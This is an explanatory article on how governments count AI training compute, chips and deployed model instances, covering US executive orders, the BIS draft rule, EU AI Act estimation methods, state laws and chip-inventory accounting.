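# Reporting and tracking AI training compute, chips and deployed instances

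## What is counted and what the counts are for

In compute reporting, AI companies tell a government how much computing power they use or hold. A report may cover the arithmetic operations used to train a model, the chips in a data centre, or the copies of a model running on a given day. The US government began collecting these figures after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule has no confirmed final version. Lawmakers elsewhere still use the order's unit of measurement.

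### Operations, training and inference

That unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of the arithmetic in AI models consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS specified in its draft that this counts as two operations, in line with industry convention. A developer who counted it as one would report half the figure for the same work.

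A model's training compute is a total, in FLOP. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The two relate roughly as distance relates to speed:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose that a developer rents 50,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days, and gets 40% utilisation out of them. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run consumes about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. (The figures are invented.)

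Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. BIS defined the term broadly, to include any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so the count should include fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model after the main run. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The same chips can usually do both, so a count of chips alone doesn't show what their owner uses them for.

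### Models, instances and agents

A model is a set of weights, in practice a very large file that its holder can copy. If a developer runs one copy of a model on each of 1,000 groups of chips, and each group handles 50 conversations at once, there is one model with 1,000 running copies and 50,000 sessions. People use "instance" for both copies and sessions, so readers can't interpret a count of instances unless the company reporting it states which it counted.

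An agent is a system built on one or more models that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending email. It may use many instances. If each agent in the example uses five sessions, the 50,000 sessions amount to 10,000 agents. If an official asked this company how many AIs it had running, it could truthfully answer 1, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000.

The proposed US rule in the Federal Register defines an AI model, an AI system and a training run, but not an instance or an agent. An agent would presumably qualify as an AI system, which BIS defined as any software, hardware or tool that operates in whole or in part using AI. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, and it does not specify a unit for officials to count.

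### Who knows which number

No single company sees all of these figures. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips, and a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The chips then go to a data centre operator, which rents them to the developer that trains the model. A deployer builds the model into a product, and a user gives it work. In the example with invented figures, each party knows the following.

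| Actor | Knows first hand | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It shipped 50,000 chips of one type to this buyer | Later resale; what the chips compute |
| Data centre operator | One customer held 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours | The training data, the tests, the purpose |
| Developer | The run took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP; earlier runs failed; who holds the weights | Copies that other companies run on their own machines |
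| Deployer | 50,000 sessions and 10,000 agents are active in its product | The compute that went into training |
| User | The task and the result | Nearly everything else |

The operator's records are the most interesting ones for a regulator because they come from outside the developer. The operator can calculate an upper limit on compute from the bill alone. At full theoretical speed, 108 million chip-hours would be 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that operators, which it calls compute providers, could learn more from the billing information and basic technical data they already collect on how customers use the hardware. The paper concludes that this data would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job used. Determining what kind of data went into training, or whether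 the developer ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data. The paper leaves open how to classify jobs reliably when customers disguise them.

Heim and colleagues noted that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. When the developer is also the operator, there is no outside record of its computing, and this is most likely among the biggest developers. They would therefore apply the same duties to computing that a firm supplies to itself.

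Executive Order 14110 covered only part of the chain from chip makers to deployers. Developers had to report on their models, and whoever held a large cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Chip makers and deployers, as such, had no reporting duty under these provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), an advocacy group's reply to the draft rule, proposed extending the duties up the chain. Chip makers would report large sales and the buyer's identity, and covered buyers would report reselling a significant number of chips.

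### Totals, unit records and verification

A total is a figure summed over many chips, runs, instances or actors, while a unit record describes just one of them. For example, an operator with eight identical chips has a total of "eight chips, 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second", while a unit record for one chip might read "serial number 0417, owned by this company, rack 3, received on 2 March". If the operator sells chip 0417 and buys another of the same type, the total stays the same, but the unit records show one departure and one arrival. Whether a regulator should care about that swap depends on what the figure is for.

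The order asked for the existence and location of each large cluster and the total computing power available in it. The Future of Life Institute wanted totals from data centres by chip type, and also a register of the individual graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) in each large cluster.

A total and a list of serial numbers are both only declarations if they come from the company itself and nobody has checked them. A list of 50,000 serial numbers is easier to check, because an inspector can pick ten and ask to see the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. The methods it lists are human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to its own use, and protection for whistleblowers. The board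 holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. One reason, according to Heim and colleagues, is that companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report.

BIS's draft rule relied almost entirely on declarations. A company would notify the bureau by email, answer its questions within 30 days, resubmit an incomplete answer within 14, and clear up remaining points within seven. This procedure would have caught gaps in a company's answers, but not false answers that were complete and consistent. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind the rule, authorises the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but the draft did not provide for routine inspections.

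### Four uses, four different numbers

The most common use of a count is to trigger legal duties. The regulator needs one figure, either the total FLOP of a training run or the speed of a cluster, to compare with a threshold. A rough estimate is enough unless it falls near the threshold. The hypothetical run, at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds the order's threshold of 10^26. Its developer would have had to report how it protected the training process and the weights, who possessed the weights, and the results of red-teaming (organised attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities). The 50,000 chips together reach 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, half the threshold for clusters, so the cluster alone would not have triggered reporting. The regulator uses the figure to decide which companies to question, and learns about risk from their answers. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to have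 to report, and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

Detecting sudden growth requires reporting the same total, under the same definition, at short intervals. A constant error does little harm, since a company that always misses a tenth of its chips will still report a doubling when its total doubles. Timing matters more, because an entire training run could begin and end between two quarterly reports. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that a cluster just at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second could complete a 10^26-operation run in 11 days. That figure assumes full theoretical speed; at 40% utilisation, the run would take 29 days. BIS partly addressed the problem by asking for activities planned over the next six months, which works if the company knows its plans and discloses them. The institute also wanted prompt notice of large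 hardware purchases, and observed that data centres are well placed to detect a jump in usage.

To measure how concentrated computing power is, a government needs totals for every large holder on the same date, and an estimate of all remaining computing power so that it can calculate shares. It must also decide whether to count a rented chip as the owner's or the tenant's. If a company owns 300,000 of a country's million chips and rents 200,000 of them to one developer, its share is 30% by ownership and 10% by use. Heim and colleagues list the national distribution of compute as one thing that provider records could show. Reports under the order would have been poorly suited to this purpose because they left out every cluster below the threshold, so shares calculated from them alone would have overstated the dominance of the largest holders.

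Checking a limit is the most demanding use of these counts. If an agreement caps a party at 100,000 chips and the party declares 95,000, a 10% margin of error either way puts the true number anywhere from 85,500 to 104,500, so the declaration doesn't show whether the party is within the limit. A party that means to cheat will also leave chips off its list, so the verifier needs both a checked total and some evidence that the list is complete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verification would offer the parties to an agreement detection of violations, deterrence and confidence-building. All three depend on evidence that the list is complete.

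### Why regulators turned to hardware

Computing power is one of three main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, takes large numbers of chips in large buildings. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and officials can measure them by speed, memory and the connections between machines. The supply chain is also narrow. According to a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The same brief reports that the compute required for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which is about a millionfold increase. Developers without a lot of hardware have had little chance of keeping up.

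Governments also had precedents for working through private intermediaries, such as airlines checking passenger lists and banks verifying customers' identities to prevent money laundering. The United States was already restricting exports of advanced chips, which gave it its own reason to track where they went.

The case has weak points because developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN board concedes, and smugglers can move chips before anyone secures them. The Future of Life Institute, though it favours chip reporting, also observes that powerful models need less compute as algorithms improve. This is a problem for a fixed FLOP threshold, because a model trained with less compute than the threshold may eventually match one that exceeded it. It is much less of a problem for a count of chips, which stays accurate whatever the chips can achieve.

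### Executive Order 14110 and the rule that followed

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The order's interim thresholds applied until the department set its own technical conditions. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. They also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

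Some reporting did take place, through a mandatory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have required notifications every April, July, October and January. After reporting an activity, a company would have had to keep filing until it had declared nothing new for seven quarters in a row. BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to a separate survey. It also kept the 10^20 figure for clusters but changed other parts of the definition. It raised the required network speed to over 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that all machines be in one data centre, and excluded sparsity, a technique that raises a chip's nominal speed by skipping zeros, from the capacity figure. Two linked sites that each fell short under the order could have counted as one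 cluster under the rule, while a cluster with slower links could have stopped counting.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that proposed rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results had halted as of that day. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the draft rule at the final-rule stage in September 2025. The entry was apparently a leftover, since it lacked the asterisk that marked new items. It may have remained because BIS had based the rule on the Defense Production Act as well as on the order. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the Commerce Department's agenda in 2026, does not list the rule as pending, completed or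 withdrawn. That is weak evidence, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. The rule's formal status is unconfirmed, since neither a final version nor a withdrawal notice is on record. A proposed rule is not binding, so unless BIS finalized it unnoticed, the quarterly reports never became mandatory.

Federal policy has since moved away from counting training operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified benchmark. Training compute still triggers legal requirements elsewhere, including in the European Union and California.

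## Reporting the compute used to train a model

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose duties based on the total number of operations that went into a model. Training software doesn't report that total, so the developer has to estimate it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describe two common methods. One starts from the size of the model and its training data, and the other starts from the chips used. A developer may use either method or its own, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30%.

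### Calculating from the model

For most large language models the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four.

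A hypothetical model with 400 billion (4 × 10^11) active parameters and 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) training tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, uses the same formula with Llama's 15 trillion training tokens and gets about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

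The formula counts only active parameters because many models send each token through only part of the network, a design called mixture of experts. If the hypothetical model had 2 × 10^12 parameters and used a fifth of them for each token, a developer who entered all of them would get 2.4 × 10^26, five times the correct figure. The token count includes repeated data each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission entered 10 trillion. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which is a small share of the total in large models unless the texts are very long.

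### Calculating from the chips

The hardware method uses the formula from the previous section, chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. The Commission's examples give Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 H100s perform about 1.19 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 4.8 × 10^25 operations in about 47 days. In practice, a developer would start with its logged chip-hours (here about 34 million) and multiply them by peak speed and utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, it would calculate each period separately and add the results.

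Logs and bills record how many chips were used and when. Utilisation is less certain because it is an average over weeks that include crashes, restarts and slow periods. For the same 30,000 chips and 47 days, the compute estimate varies with utilisation as follows.

| Utilisation | Training compute | Change from the 40% figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | −25% |
| 35% | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP | −12.5% |
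| 40% | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | none |
| 45% | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP | +12.5% |
| 50% | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | +25% |

If a developer reports 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP on the assumption of 40% utilisation, each percentage point of utilisation accounts for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported figure is within the Commission's margin if the true utilisation was between 28% and 52%.

Peak speed can cause a larger error because it depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so 40% of the 16-bit peak is about the same speed as 20% of the 8-bit peak. A developer who multiplies the utilisation for one format by the peak for the other will be wrong by a factor of about two.

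### Using both methods together

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both results and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For example, if one method gave 8 × 10^25 and the other gave 1.4 times as much, 1.12 × 10^26, the results would fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 threshold used in American laws. Their geometric mean would be 9.5 × 10^25, so the model would be 5% below the threshold.

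The averaging rule is somewhat arbitrary, but the case for reporting both figures is stronger. Hardware records tend to cover everything the chips did, including work the developer left out of its account, so they provide a rough upper limit on the training compute. If the two figures differ widely, the regulator can ask why.

In one example, the annex to the Commission's guidelines estimates that training a language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100 chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The other formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives that total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The guidelines don't give its token count. The true utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the chips may have spent much of their time on something else, such as running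 a larger model for the small one to imitate. A reader who saw only the total couldn't detect this discrepancy, but the Commission decided that one method is enough.

### What belongs in the total

Both formulas give a precise answer only after someone has decided which computation to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for this. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The EU AI Act also includes activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

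Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for such rules. They start from the position that a developer should count all the computing it spent developing the model, even if the final version didn't strictly need it. They worry that if any activity is exempt, companies will hide work under it. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches.

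The European Commission takes a middle position, under which providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts only compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material dependent on the model's current state.

**Failed runs.** Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count the rejected versions, since choosing among them is part of development. The Commission exempts computing that contributed only what people learned from it, such as exploratory research. An abandoned training run would presumably be exempt too. But if the developer starts the final model from the abandoned run's weights, or merges them into it, the Commission counts the computing used to produce those weights. The developer's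 records therefore need to show where each set of weights came from.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than updating the model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the attempts because these depend on the model's state at that moment. The Commission's list doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule appears to cover both attempts and updates. The list does exempt the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

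**Synthetic data.** Generating text requires only the forward pass, so its compute is about 2 × parameters × tokens generated. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters that generates 7.5 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps one token in ten, training a model of the same size on those tokens uses only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission therefore also counts the compute used to generate the discarded tokens. It exempts generating publicly accessible data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

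A developer could exploit that exemption by publishing its synthetic data, which would remove the compute used to generate the data from its total. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, but they suggest that anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months, could still count. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data if another developer could reuse it.

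In **distillation**, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which, they write, V3 learned. They would include the compute used to train the teacher in the student's total. The Commission exempts that compute but counts the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher.

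Whether to count the teacher's training compute in the student's total depends on what the total is supposed to measure. The teacher should be included if the total measures how much compute the developer used to obtain a capability. If the total is a guide to how capable the student is, including the teacher can mislead, because one teacher that took 10^26 FLOP could put a dozen small and fairly weak students over the threshold. Leaving the teacher out can also mislead, because a strong student may then have a low total.

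**Later fine-tuning.** The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pre-training run starts, including work after release, as work on the same model, and the provider keeps a running total of the compute used. Fine-tuning usually adds little. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one common form, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for the largest Llama 3 model.

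If another company modifies the model, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, that is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. The original developer may be the only one who knows the true figure. If it doesn't disclose that figure, companies that modify the model can face a limit almost five times lower.

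**Safety work.** Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage them. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a way an auditor could check. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming but not refusal training, which counts because it updates the model's parameters.

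These choices can determine whether a law applies. The next table adds invented amounts to the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the worked example and applies four rules to the same project. All figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP. The synthetic data is private but reusable, and the teacher is the developer's own unreleased model.

| Activity | Final pre-training run only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
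|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning before release | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Abandoned runs | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| Training of the teacher | – | – | – | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **4.8** | **6.2** | **6.8** | **11.6** |

The highest of the four totals is about 2.4 times the lowest, a wider gap than a plausible error in utilisation would cause. Only the highest exceeds 10^26, so the dispute over what to include could determine whether California's law applies to this developer. The dispute would make no difference under the EU's threshold of 10^25, which all four totals exceed.

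For this reason the most practical of the seven principles may be the requirement for itemised reports. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but the developer would have to list each item, estimate and exemption. For instance, a developer that buys answers from another company's closed model could estimate the compute used from the market price. A regulator with such a list could apply its own rule, or one adopted later, without asking the company to redo the report. Erben and colleagues would limit the burden by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total.

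### What the laws ask for

Among the laws compared here, only the EU AI Act clearly requires developers to report a model's training compute to the government. California and New York use compute to decide which developers have duties, which concern safety plans, risk assessments and incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced models, takes the same approach. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

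| Law | Compute threshold | Must the developer report the figure? | Who files, and when | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Yes, with the method of estimation | The provider, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | A summary of the training content; no duty to publish the figure |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | No, trigger only | Frontier developers publish a report at release and notify the state of serious incidents; large ones also send summaries of risks from internal use | Release reports; safety frameworks of large developers |
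| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | No, trigger only | From January 2027, large developers register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks of large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 | No, trigger only | Frontier developers publish a report at release and report incidents within 72 hours; large ones register every year | Release reports, safety frameworks, audit summaries and a list of registered large developers |

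Only the general type of the Illinois bill, SB 315, is clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups it with the California and New York laws and describes it as awaiting signature. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a guide to the federal bill from one of its sponsors, lists SB 315 among the state laws that the federal bill's preemption clause targets. That clause would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. If Congress passed the bill, the federal definition of training compute would largely replace the state ones.

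**How the European filing works.** The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It places such models in a systemic-risk class, and their providers must assess and reduce the dangers. The European Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. For models outside the systemic-risk class, providers count only the computing that directly contributed to parameter updates. They use the broader count when checking whether a model has reached 10^25 FLOP.

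Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the developer must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it later meets the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know whether a model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. With an early notice, the regulator learns that a large model is coming but has no trained model to examine yet, so Erben and colleagues suggest further filings once training ends and once the model is final.

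The notification states the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider estimated it. Two digits suggest more precision than the 30% margin supports. The margin also means that a provider whose good-faith estimate is just below the threshold, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, has no duty to notify, although the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission would not normally see that estimate, since only providers above the threshold send one.

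A provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class despite the compute used to train it. The provider has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. The Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has the underlying capabilities. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The obligations took effect in August 2025, and under the guidelines, enforcement with fines began a year later.

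Under the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its further duties depend on its revenue and AI development spending. A large frontier developer has, with its affiliates, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A very large one has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and it must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety practices. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the top group. It welcomes the decision to apply the basic duties without a revenue minimum, because the minimum in an earlier federal draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing.

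Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, each sufficient on its own, because a developer can exchange one for the other. For example, a developer can avoid the large amount of computing needed to generate training data by paying people to write it, which is more expensive. The bill uses both measures but combines them, so a company that spends $20 billion and stays below 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer.

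The bill's counting rule includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or abandoned runs. On a literal reading, a small company that lightly fine-tuned an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might have to count all of the original training, because the bill has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

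The bill would not require developers to state the compute figure in any document. The release report includes information such as intended uses and risk assessments, and the registration form covers owners, addresses and contacts. A developer that calculates 9.5 × 10^25 concludes that it isn't covered and files nothing, and no official checks the calculation. The California law has the same gap. The government could find such a developer only through other evidence, such as the operator's records described earlier or the checks on declared training described later.

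### Does training compute still identify the right models?

All these laws assume that models with more training compute tend to be more capable. The evidence for this is good in pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which larger training runs made the models better at predicting the next token. The relation is weaker for particular skills. They describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The gain was specific to that kind of test, and they note that small models still appear to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones.

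Critics can now also argue that a regulator ranking models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above its more capable successor, GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5, and attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't published either total. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

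Training compute also does not reflect improvements made at inference. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, for example by having it explore many possible solutions and choose the best. Osogami argues that training compute is therefore a poor measure for AI agents whose abilities come largely from such reasoning.

Osogami himself explains why adding inference to the legal count would be hard. Researchers know much less about how performance grows with inference compute than with training compute. Several users may unknowingly run the same agent on the same problem, which raises the chance that one of them gets a dangerous result. An agent may store its results for another agent to use, so it is unclear where one run ends. And if an agent keeps learning from its work, training and inference merge. Osogami proposes limiting how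 many steps an agent may take without human involvement, but he concedes that no method is currently better than training compute for evaluating risks of human extinction.

Defenders of the thresholds accept much of this criticism. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* states that training compute is an incomplete and imprecise measure of risk. The threshold should select models for closer examination, and tests of those models should determine what happens next. Training compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before there is a model to test, and outsiders can check it afterwards. The threshold also spares universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

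This is a good reply to complaints that a threshold includes harmless models, since that mistake leads to some paperwork and an examination. It is a weaker reply when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the model is then not examined. Algorithmic progress makes such cases more likely. The same article cites research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training budget would. At that pace, a developer in 2026 could achieve with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP what took 10^25 in 2023.

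The success of the filter argument therefore depends on what else a law provides. The EU AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, whatever its training compute. Officials could therefore have included an efficient model such as GPT-5, going by Epoch AI's estimate, even if it had fallen below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition depends on compute alone, so the bill doesn't cover a model below 10^26, however capable it is.

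Where to set the threshold is also disputed. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, but the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold covers more models every year and regulators can examine only so many. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, with reviews twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This assumes that the purpose is to monitor those models. If the purpose is to cover every model above a given level of danger, the threshold should be lowered as algorithms improve.

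The Commission can change the threshold, which dates from 2023, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note.

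Casper and colleagues also want the threshold and the counting rules updated quarterly or every six months. The American bill would require a review at least every two years, in which the responsible Commerce Department official must consider algorithmic efficiency, but that official could only raise the threshold. If more efficient training allowed models below 10^26 to have dangerous capabilities, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

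## Reporting chip stocks and following single chips

The compute used in a training run is a finished quantity once the run ends, but a stock of chips keeps changing as deliveries arrive and old hardware leaves. A company that has to report its stock every quarter can use the same account that a warehouse keeps:

opening stock + receipts − transfers − retirements = closing stock

Receipts are chips that arrive, whether the company bought them or moved them from another site. Transfers are chips that leave for another owner or site, and retirements are chips the company has scrapped. Each quarter's opening stock should equal the previous quarter's closing stock, so officials can check each report against the last. They can also compare different companies' reports, since every transfer should appear as a receipt in another account. If one company reports sending 400 chips to another, and the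 second reports receiving 250, either 150 chips are missing or one of the reports is wrong.

### Two quarters with the same total

Suppose an operator holds 10,000 H100s at the end of March. Over the next three months it sells 400 of them to a foreign buyer and receives 400 others from a supplier, so it again holds 10,000 at the end of June. It could file either of the following accounts.

| | Complete account | Account that omits both movements |
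|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 31 March | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Receipts | 400 | 0 |
| Transfers | 400 | 0 |
| Retirements | 0 | 0 |
| Closing stock, 30 June | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both accounts balance and give the true closing figure, so an operator can hide the sale by also hiding the purchase. Serial numbers would reveal the exchange, because the March and June lists would have only 9,600 numbers in common. The regulator could then ask where the other 400 chips on the March list went and search other companies' lists for them. The operator could submit the March list again, but an inspector could then find that 400 of the listed chips were missing from the building.

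Accounts of chip sales conflict in the US investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that prosecutors suspect of smuggling chips to China. *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of other outlets' reporting, relays two Bloomberg findings. The sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia disclosed to the US government were about 50,000 chips short. Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, although Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to the company that June. Both accounts could be accurate if the processors came through another seller. Serial numbers would help settle this, since Nvidia could look up each processor's first buyer. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with export control laws.

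### Adding different chips together

A count of chips works well only when the chips are alike. If the 400 new chips in the example were B300s, a newer Nvidia model, the operator would still report 10,000 chips, but their combined computing power would rise by almost 10%. Governments and researchers therefore convert counts of different chips into a common unit.

The US government's unit is total processing performance, or TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's commentary, defines it as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. The factor of two counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, as in counts of training compute. Counted this way, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800.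 On 8-bit numbers the rate doubles and the length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

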